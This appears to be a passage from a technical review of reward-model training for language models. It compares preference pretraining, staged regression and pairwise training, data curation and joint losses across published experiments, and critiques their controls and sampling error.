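Preference pretraining produced the biggest gains in code. With 7,000 fine-tuning pairs, it raised the larger model's score from 60.8 to 69.3 on one coding test and from 70.5 to 78.8 on another. One would expect forum data to help here, because Stack Exchange has many programming questions and HelpSteer2 is too small to cover them well. Safety results for the larger model were mixed with 100,000 pairs or more.

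Most of the improvement came within the first 5 million forum pairs. Training on 10 and then 15 million pairs raised accuracy on the answer-key tests fairly steadily, while the other measures fluctuated.

Preference pretraining also seems to have helped when the reward model trained a policy. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the same in-house preferences, one of them after the forum stage, and used each for reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B. With the forum-trained reward model, the policy scored 64.5 instead of 56.6 on in-house coding prompts and 93.1 instead of 91.1 on Arena Hard. In their summary, they report in-house gains of 4 to 8%, but only three of the five in-house tests improved by that many points, while maths improved by 2.3 and open questions by 1.1.

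### A first stage without preferences

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trains a pairwise judge, which outputs "A" or "B", in two stages. In the first, which needs no preference labels, the model learns to write both answers, one after the other, given only the prompt. In the second, it learns from labelled pairs which answer is better. The idea is that a model that can produce a second answer in light of the first has learned something about how answers differ.

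*GRAM* reports an 11-point lead on RewardBench over a reward model trained with the pairwise loss on the same labels (85.1 against 74.1, both from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct). More than half of that lead doesn't come from the first stage, because a judge trained without it scored 80.0. The reward model also looks like a weak baseline, since Ahrabian and colleagues got 83.2 from the same base model with a far smaller dataset, though they probably used regression instead of the pairwise loss.

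In the ablation, removing the first stage lowered the score by 3.9 points. This also removed the stage's unlabelled data, but that data may not have been new. The first stage used unlabelled answer pairs from Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the labelled pairs. If both stages used the same 400,000 pairs, as the description suggests, the judge without the first stage was still trained on every answer, and the gain came from an extra task on the same text. The ablation would then be closer to a matched-data control than anything in *WorldPM*, although the two-stage judge still had about twice as much training.

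When the first stage trained the judge to write only the first answer, the judge lost 1.9 points instead of 3.9, so about half of the gain did not depend on the second answer. Training a model to write a single answer to a prompt is ordinary instruction tuning, so this half could come from further instruction tuning of an already instruction-tuned model.

Another experiment varied the subject of the unlabelled text. Each judge saw 100,000 unlabelled pairs and then 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries.

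| Unlabelled data in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| General, with summaries filtered out | 67.4 |
| General, with some summaries | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

Data from the target domain helped most, but text without summaries still accounts for 10.9 points of the 18.2-point gain. The starting figure of 56.5 is suspiciously low for an 8-billion-parameter model with 5,000 labelled pairs, and not far above guessing, so the first stage may have partly compensated for a training run that had gone badly.

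Training a model to write two answers in a row may not help a reward model that scores each answer alone. Askell and colleagues found that next-token prediction on forum text did not help without the pairwise loss. Writing both answers is useful training for a judge that reads them together, but a reward model that scores them separately would benefit only if this first stage improved its features.

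### When the target is unusual

General preference data may be of little use if the target task has a different standard for a good answer. In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained a small reward model to score maths tutors' replies. A good reply asks a guiding question or gives a hint instead of giving away the solution. They tested whether the model scores an expert teacher's revision above the novice's original reply.

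The reward model's accuracy reportedly rose from 0.79 to 0.80 with preference pretraining, and to 0.84 with more tutoring data. The dataset behind the test has only 700 conversation snippets, so a one-point gain is too small to be meaningful, and even the rise to 0.84 would be at the edge of sampling error. If the figures hold, the pattern makes sense, because ordinary preference data tends to reward complete, correct answers, which a tutor should hold back. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 88% of the benchmark's maths problems, but the reward model preferred its replies to those of real teachers only 6% of the time.

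*CMI-RewardBench*, the pipeline for generated music, has a stronger case for a separate first round, because that round is also about music and the human-labelled dataset is small. But the machine-made labels in the first round can pass on the labelling model's mistakes, and softening the labels only partly reduces the damage. A fair test of the first round would compare the full pipeline with a single run that mixes the machine-labelled and human-labelled pairs and gives the human ones more weight.

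### Target size and the extra data

Preference pretraining helps most when the target dataset has hundreds or a few thousand pairs. The effect is smaller at 100,000 pairs, and at 800,000 a large model gains almost nothing on average. *GRAM* is consistent with this. After general training, its judge needed only 3,000 labelled summary pairs to reach 75.6% accuracy, against 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000. That general training included preference labels, so the result can't be attributed to the unlabelled stage alone. A developer with a small budget should probably look for a base model or a public dataset close to the target before paying for more labels. One with 800,000 good pairs can skip preference pretraining, unless the model is small and judging answers that have an answer key matters a lot.

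The shrinking gain also suggests that the benefit comes from the extra pairs rather than the order of training. Extra pairs should matter most when the target dataset is small, whereas a benefit from training order would have no obvious reason to fade as that dataset grows. *WorldPM* doesn't prove this, because its baseline never trained on the forum pairs.

Replacing the stages with a single run on all the data is not simple, however, because the datasets differ so much in size. Mixed with 15 million forum pairs, HelpSteer2's 7,000 would make up about one pair in 2,100, or roughly five in each of *WorldPM*'s batches of 10,000. Wherever the two sources disagreed, the model would learn the forum's preference. Multiplying HelpSteer2's weight by a thousand would fix the balance, but it would also make those few pairs very easy to memorise. Training on them last avoids the problem, because a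 short final run can correct the ranking without being outweighed by millions of forum votes. *Command A* also puts a large first stage before a smaller one. Separate stages may therefore be useful as a way of weighting the data, and a matched-data control would have to try several mixing weights to show that the order itself made a difference.

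## Sequential fine-tuning stages against a single pairwise stage

A developer can also split fine-tuning itself into stages, training on one set of human labels and then on another. The best evidence for this approach comes from Wang and colleagues, who had both helpfulness ratings and preference pairs for the same answers. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to predict the ratings, then trained the resulting regression model on the pairs. For all three versions of the pairwise loss, this produced a higher RewardBench score than training the language model on the pairs directly.

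| Pairwise loss | From the language model | From the regression model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 | 1.2 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 1.5 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 1.0 |

### Regression first, then comparisons

Three gains in the same direction are more convincing than one, but they aren't independent because all three runs started from the same regression model. If that model had turned out unusually well by chance, all three scores would have been higher.

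The plain loss's baseline may also be a little low. When training started from the language model, the plain loss did best at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the highest of the three tried, so a higher rate might have worked better. After regression, every version did best at the lowest rate, 1 × 10⁻⁶, so a lower rate might have improved those runs too.

The regression model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons. Adding a pairwise stage with the plain loss lowered the score by 0.3, the margin loss left it unchanged, and the scaled loss raised it by 0.7. A developer with preference pairs therefore gains about a point by adding a rating stage first, while a developer with ratings gains at most 0.7 points by adding a pairwise stage, a difference within sampling error.

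The published score of 94.1 reflects a further step that involves no training. Wang and colleagues took the change that the pairwise stage had made to each of the regression model's weights and made it 52% larger. This raised Reasoning from 96.7 to 98.1 and Safety from 94.3 to 95.1, but lowered Chat from 98.0 to 97.5. They chose the 52% using RewardBench scores, so the extra 0.4 points shouldn't count in favour of staging. A developer could also extrapolate a single-stage model in the same way, starting from the language model it was trained from. Wang and colleagues report extrapolation only for the two-stage model with the scaled loss.

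The opposite order did worse. When they started from the model trained with the scaled pairwise loss, regression on helpfulness gave 92.2, below the 93.0 that regression reached by itself. Chat and Chat-Hard improved slightly, but Safety fell from 94.6 to 91.5 and Reasoning from 95.8 to 93.7. Wang and colleagues blame the scale of the scores, since their pairwise scores ran from about −35 to 5 while the ratings ran from 0 to 4. (That range belongs to the final extrapolated model, so the scores in the reverse experiment may have had a different spread.)

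Suppose an answer has a rating of 3 and the pairwise model gives it −15. The squared error is 324, compared with 9 for a new score head that outputs zero. Raising the constant *b* would fix most of this, but the optimiser, AdamW, changes each weight by only roughly the learning rate at every update. Over about 310 updates at a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, *b* could rise by only about 0.0003. Training therefore had to raise the scores by changing the head's other weights and the network beneath, which could easily damage abilities that the ratings don't cover, such as judging refusals.

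A developer could avoid the problem by shrinking the head's weights and resetting *b* before the regression stage, which would put the scores on the rating scale without changing their order. Until someone tries this fix, the reverse experiment is weak evidence that comparisons have to come last.

### What each model had seen

The single-stage pairwise model wasn't trained on the ratings, so it isn't a matched-data control for the two-stage model. The table lists the labels used for each relevant result.

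| Training | Ratings | Preferences | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Yes | No | 93.0 |
| Scaled pairwise loss | No | Yes | 92.7 |
| Regression, then pairwise loss on pairs made from the ratings | Yes | No | 92.9 |
| Regression, then pairwise loss on preferences | Yes | Yes | 93.7 |
| Pairwise loss on preferences, then regression | Yes | Yes | 92.2 |

The two-stage model had about 20,000 ratings that the pairwise model lacked. The pairwise model had also never seen about 6,500 of the rated answers, because the preference filter had removed their pairs. In the rating stage, two epochs of regression added roughly 310 updates to the pairwise run's 53, and compute rose from 8 to 32 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips. Any of these differences could explain a one-point gain.

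One comparison in the table does hold the data fixed, and there, adding a pairwise stage on pairs made from the same ratings did not improve the results. This isn't conclusive, because the regression model had little left to learn from those pairs. But it fits the simpler explanation that the two-stage model did better because it learned from two sets of labels.

The experiments lack a control that learns from the ratings and the preferences together in a single run. Without it, the results support collecting both kinds of label, which is Wang and colleagues' main conclusion, but don't show that a model has to learn from them one after the other.

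There is also no test of whether the added stage improves a policy. In the PPO experiment, the best reward model produced a better policy than an older one, but the older one started from Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 and was trained only on ratings. The policies also received different amounts of training, because a second round of PPO helped with the new reward model but not with the old one. A direct test would run PPO once with the regression model that scored 93.0 and once with the two-stage model that scored 93.7. It might well find no difference, since Malik and colleagues got policies that performed about the same from reward models whose accuracy differed by up to nearly 19 points.

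### Noisy pairs first, clean pairs last

Both stages of Cohere's recipe for *Command A* use soft-label cross-entropy, a form of the pairwise loss, and differ only in their data and settings.

| | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | About 4 million, lower quality | About 350,000, high quality |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Highest learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

An ensemble of reward models relabelled the 4 million lower-quality pairs before training. The high-quality set includes the pairs with the most trusted labels, and training on it uses a much lower learning rate, which keeps each update small.

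Stage two's smaller batches partly offset its lower learning rate. If batch size counts pairs and training uses each pair once, stage one has about 3,900 updates and stage two about 21,900. Multiplying the number of updates by the highest learning rate gives a rough limit on how far training can move a weight. By that measure, stage two can move the weights about 40% as far as stage one with less than a tenth of the pairs. The schedule therefore gives each clean pair roughly five times the influence of a noisy one, although the loss itself weights all pairs equally.

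Cohere's developers adopted two stages because of the collapse on a second epoch. That is a good reason not to repeat data, but it doesn't favour two stages over one, because a single shuffled run would also use each pair only once. The better argument for staging is that clean pairs would make up only 8% of a shuffled run, though a developer could correct for that by giving the clean pairs more weight.

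The resulting model scored 92.7 on RewardBench and averaged 72.3 on RMB, a harder benchmark that includes choosing the best of several answers. *Command A*'s description of the recipe doesn't include scores for training on the clean pairs alone, for the model after stage one, or for a single run on mixed data. The recipe therefore shows that a major developer found staging practical, but not that staging beats a well-weighted single run.

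### Results from one pairwise run

Several reward models reach similar or higher scores without an added stage. They all start from instruction-tuned language models and use the plain pairwise loss.

| Reward model | Base model | Pairs | Batch size | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 82,000 | 128 | 92.5 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | Gemma-2-27B-it | 82,000 | 128 | 93.8 |
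| Nemotron-Cascade 72B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 82,000 | 256 | 95.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26 million | 10,240 | 96.4 |

For the two original Skywork models, Liu and colleagues attached a randomly initialized score head and trained for two epochs, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the smaller model and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the larger. They report no collapse in the second epoch. After they removed training prompts that might overlap with RewardBench, the scores rose to 93.1 and 94.3.

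*Nemotron-Cascade* trained its reward model for one epoch at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. More than half of its 82,000 pairs came from two human-labelled datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. For some of the others, a strong language model answered a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, and a weaker one answered the real prompt. The weaker model's answer is labelled as better, so the reward model can't rank these pairs correctly by favouring polish. Asking the strong model to plant subtle errors didn't work.

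All of these models except the smaller original Skywork model score above 93.7, the score of the two-stage model that Wang and colleagues trained. But this comparison is at least as uneven as theirs, because the base models differ and even the smallest of these datasets has twelve times as many pairs as HelpSteer2-Preference. The table shows that a developer can reach a high score without extra stages, but it doesn't show whether extra stages would have helped.

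The two models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct allow a more useful comparison because they use the same loss and neither has an added training stage. The newer data adds 3.3 points on RewardBench over the cleaned-up version of the older model. The average across the seven benchmarks that Liu and colleagues report rises from 69.1 to 85.8, and no sequence of stages discussed here has produced a gain near that size. The batch size and schedule also changed, but the team found that the larger batches saved about 35% of the compute without changing final performance.

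A single training run still depends heavily on the model it starts from. When *Nemotron-Cascade* applied its recipe to Qwen3-14B in reasoning mode, the reward model scored 46.4, worse than guessing. In non-reasoning mode, it scored 91.7, still below the 93.2 of the older Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. *Nemotron-Cascade* suggests that Qwen3's training may have concentrated on maths and code instead of general preferences. That may explain why Qwen3 scored below Qwen2.5, but it hardly explains the gap between the two modes, since both runs used the same model. A mismatch between the preference data and the reasoning format seems a more likely cause of that gap.

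### Dropping, ordering or weighting noisy data

Liu and colleagues chose their 82,000 pairs from a pool of 378,000, and they also trained both base models on the whole pool. Scores were lower with the whole pool, at 91.8 instead of 92.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 92.6 instead of 93.8 for the larger one. Both models did much worse when trained on a different public mixture of 700,000 pairs, scoring 86.9 and 88.1. With that mixture, the smaller model scored only 67.3 on Chat-Hard, 20 points below its score with the selected pairs.

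Cohere's schedule addresses this problem in another way. A developer with some clean pairs and many noisy ones can drop the noisy ones, train on them first, or mix everything and give the noisy ones less weight. In the Skywork experiment, dropping the noisy pairs worked better than mixing them in at equal weight, though the difference for the smaller model could be sampling error. The experiment did not test whether the roughly 300,000 rejected pairs would have helped as a first stage. *Command A* describes training on the noisy pairs first but does not report trying either alternative.

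For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues corrected noisy labels in a two-stage data preparation pipeline. They then trained the released reward models on the resulting pairs, using only the plain pairwise loss.

The first stage runs for eight rounds and produces about a million pairs. In each round, the team trains a reward model and tests it on pairs that people have checked. The team then searches an unchecked pool for pairs similar to those the model got wrong or was unsure about. The search returns eight similar pairs for each pair the model got wrong, and 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, for each pair where the model gave the correct label a probability *p* above one half. For the egg pair, with a probability of 0.69, it would return three. Language models label the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

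The second stage processes tens of millions of public pairs without further human work. Language models judge a pair again only if the best reward model from the first stage disagrees with its label. Another filter keeps pairs whose labels agree with both a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs and either the language models or the best reward model. The pipeline keeps 26 million of 40 million pairs. An experimental version also adds rejected pairs with their labels reversed and reaches 97.8 on RewardBench.

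In a sequence of training stages, the model's weights carry what it learned from the early data into later stages. Here, the early reward models pass that on through labels instead. A practical advantage is that any base model can learn from the labels, and the team used them to train eight reward models. The results still varied with the base model. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same 26 million pairs as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 93.7, which was 2.7 points lower.

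Curation matters. In an earlier experiment with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the score, while adding curated pairs kept raising it. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters, on the average of six benchmarks.

Most of the benefit seems to come from careful human checking. In a test of one round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4. Those who also had search engines, language models and written guidance for each pair raised it to 74.2. Filtering the data with language models alone added 0.1.

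Moving the stages into the data takes time and money. Over about nine months, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. Liu and colleagues didn't train a staged model on the same 26 million pairs as a control. They also consider it infeasible to rerun the whole pipeline with each part removed in turn. Their results show that a single training run is enough when the data is good, but much of the work of a longer pipeline then goes into preparing that data.

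### A direct run against preference pretraining

*Nemotron-Cascade* reports a small experiment that is the closest published test of adding a stage against training directly. It compares two reward models trained on the paper's 82,000 pairs, one starting from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the other from WorldPM-72B, a Qwen2.5 model that had already been trained on 15 million preference pairs.

| Starting model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
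|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 95.15 | 98.60 | 89.69 | 93.92 | 98.40 |
| WorldPM-72B | 94.08 | 97.77 | 86.40 | 93.78 | 98.36 |

The model that started from WorldPM did better early in training, but the direct model caught up and finished 1.07 points ahead. That lead amounts to about 20 test pairs, 15 of them in Chat-Hard. It is too small to show that preference pretraining made the model worse, unless the two models made mostly the same mistakes.

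In this comparison, unlike most of the others here, the losing model had more training data. The pretrained model was trained on 15 million more pairs and gained nothing, so neither the extra pairs nor the extra stage helped much on this test. WorldPM reports a similar result from its own experiments, in which a 72-billion-parameter model gained nothing on RewardBench from preference pretraining once it had 100,000 target pairs.

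There are two reasons for caution. RewardBench may miss the benefit of preference pretraining, because WorldPM's largest gains came on coding tests and other tasks with an answer key. The starting models may also have differed in other ways. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes WorldPM only as a further-trained Qwen2.5-72B, while the direct run began with the instruction-tuned version. If WorldPM started from the base version, the direct model had instruction tuning that the WorldPM model lacked.

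### Both losses in one run

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* combines ratings and preferences without staging them. The method, SMORM, puts two score heads on one network. One head outputs a single score and learns from preference pairs, and the other predicts several ratings, such as helpfulness and verbosity. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)) + Σₖ (*s*ₖ − *y*ₖ)²

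where *s*ₖ is the predicted rating for attribute *k* and *y*ₖ the rating that people gave. The pairs and the rated answers can come from different datasets. Separate heads also avoid the clash of scales that may have spoiled the reverse order, because the pairwise scores can take any range without disturbing the predicted ratings.

The two losses are added without a weighting factor, but the squared error has more influence early in training. Suppose both heads give the egg answers 1.2 and 0.4, and the helpfulness ratings are 4 and 1. The gradient on answer A's score is −0.31 from the pairwise loss and −5.6 from the squared error, 18 times as large. The two gradients become equal only when the predicted rating is within about 0.16 of its target. Early training therefore mostly fits the ratings, and the comparisons gain influence as the predictions improve. A joint run can resemble regression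 followed by training on comparisons, without a developer choosing when to switch.

The main experiment used Gemma-2B-it, the 82,000 Skywork pairs, and HelpSteer2 ratings for answers that appear in both datasets. Only about 7,200 of the pairs came from HelpSteer2, so at most 9% had ratings. To test for reward hacking, the researchers trained a policy with PPO and, in a separate test, used each reward model to choose the best of up to 405 answers. Both tests used prompts from a different dataset, and the researchers judged the results with a larger, 7-billion-parameter reward model.

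SMORM did better than all four alternatives in both tests, even when it used only the pairwise head. One alternative used the same two kinds of label but trained two separate models and averaged their scores. It avoided reward hacking under PPO, but when choosing among many answers it did worse than a model trained on pairs alone. Comparing it with SMORM is close to a matched-data control for joint against separate training, so sharing a network seems to matter.

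The comparison does not test joint training against sequential training, because none of the four alternatives learned from ratings and then from pairs. The baseline trained with the pairwise loss alone saw the same prompts and answers but not the ratings, as in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiment. The paper also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained jointly outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline that used the same ratings. The smaller model also had the preference pairs, so its advantage could come from the joint loss, the extra labels, or both.

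A theorem in the paper is meant to explain why the pairwise head does well alone. Under certain assumptions, the average predicted rating *r*ₘ of any answer satisfies

*r*ₘ ≥ *c* × *r*ₛ − ε

where *r*ₛ is the pairwise score, and *c* and ε are constants. A high pairwise score thus guarantees a minimum average rating. But the theorem assumes that the hidden states have limited size, which limits both scores, so some large enough ε always makes the inequality true. It is informative only if ε is small, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that. A higher minimum also doesn't mean a higher rating. The experiments are better evidence than the proof.

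### What a fair test would need

No experiment in this section compares direct pairwise training with a full pipeline that includes both preference pretraining and a conversion stage. A smaller question, whether ratings and preferences work better in sequence or together, would be fairly easy to answer with the HelpSteer2 data. One group of models would train on the ratings and then the preferences, while the other would train on both throughout, using the joint loss. Both groups would see each label equally often and get the same number of updates and the same search over learning rates. The joint group would also need to be trained with a few weightings of the two losses, since a developer who trains in stages chooses a weighting through the schedule.

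Based on the compute that Wang and colleagues report, a run on both kinds of label takes about 32 hours on one eight-chip machine. Three seeds for each of the two groups would take eight days, not counting any search over settings. RewardBench alone would be too small to judge the result, because sampling error could easily hide a true difference of 0.7 points even if the two groups shared most of their mistakes. The comparison would need several benchmarks and the result for every test pair.

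Testing the full pipeline would take far more compute, because each mixing weight requires a separate pass over millions of forum pairs. A small base model would require less, but the result might not hold for large models, since the benefit of forum data depended on model size in WorldPM's experiments.
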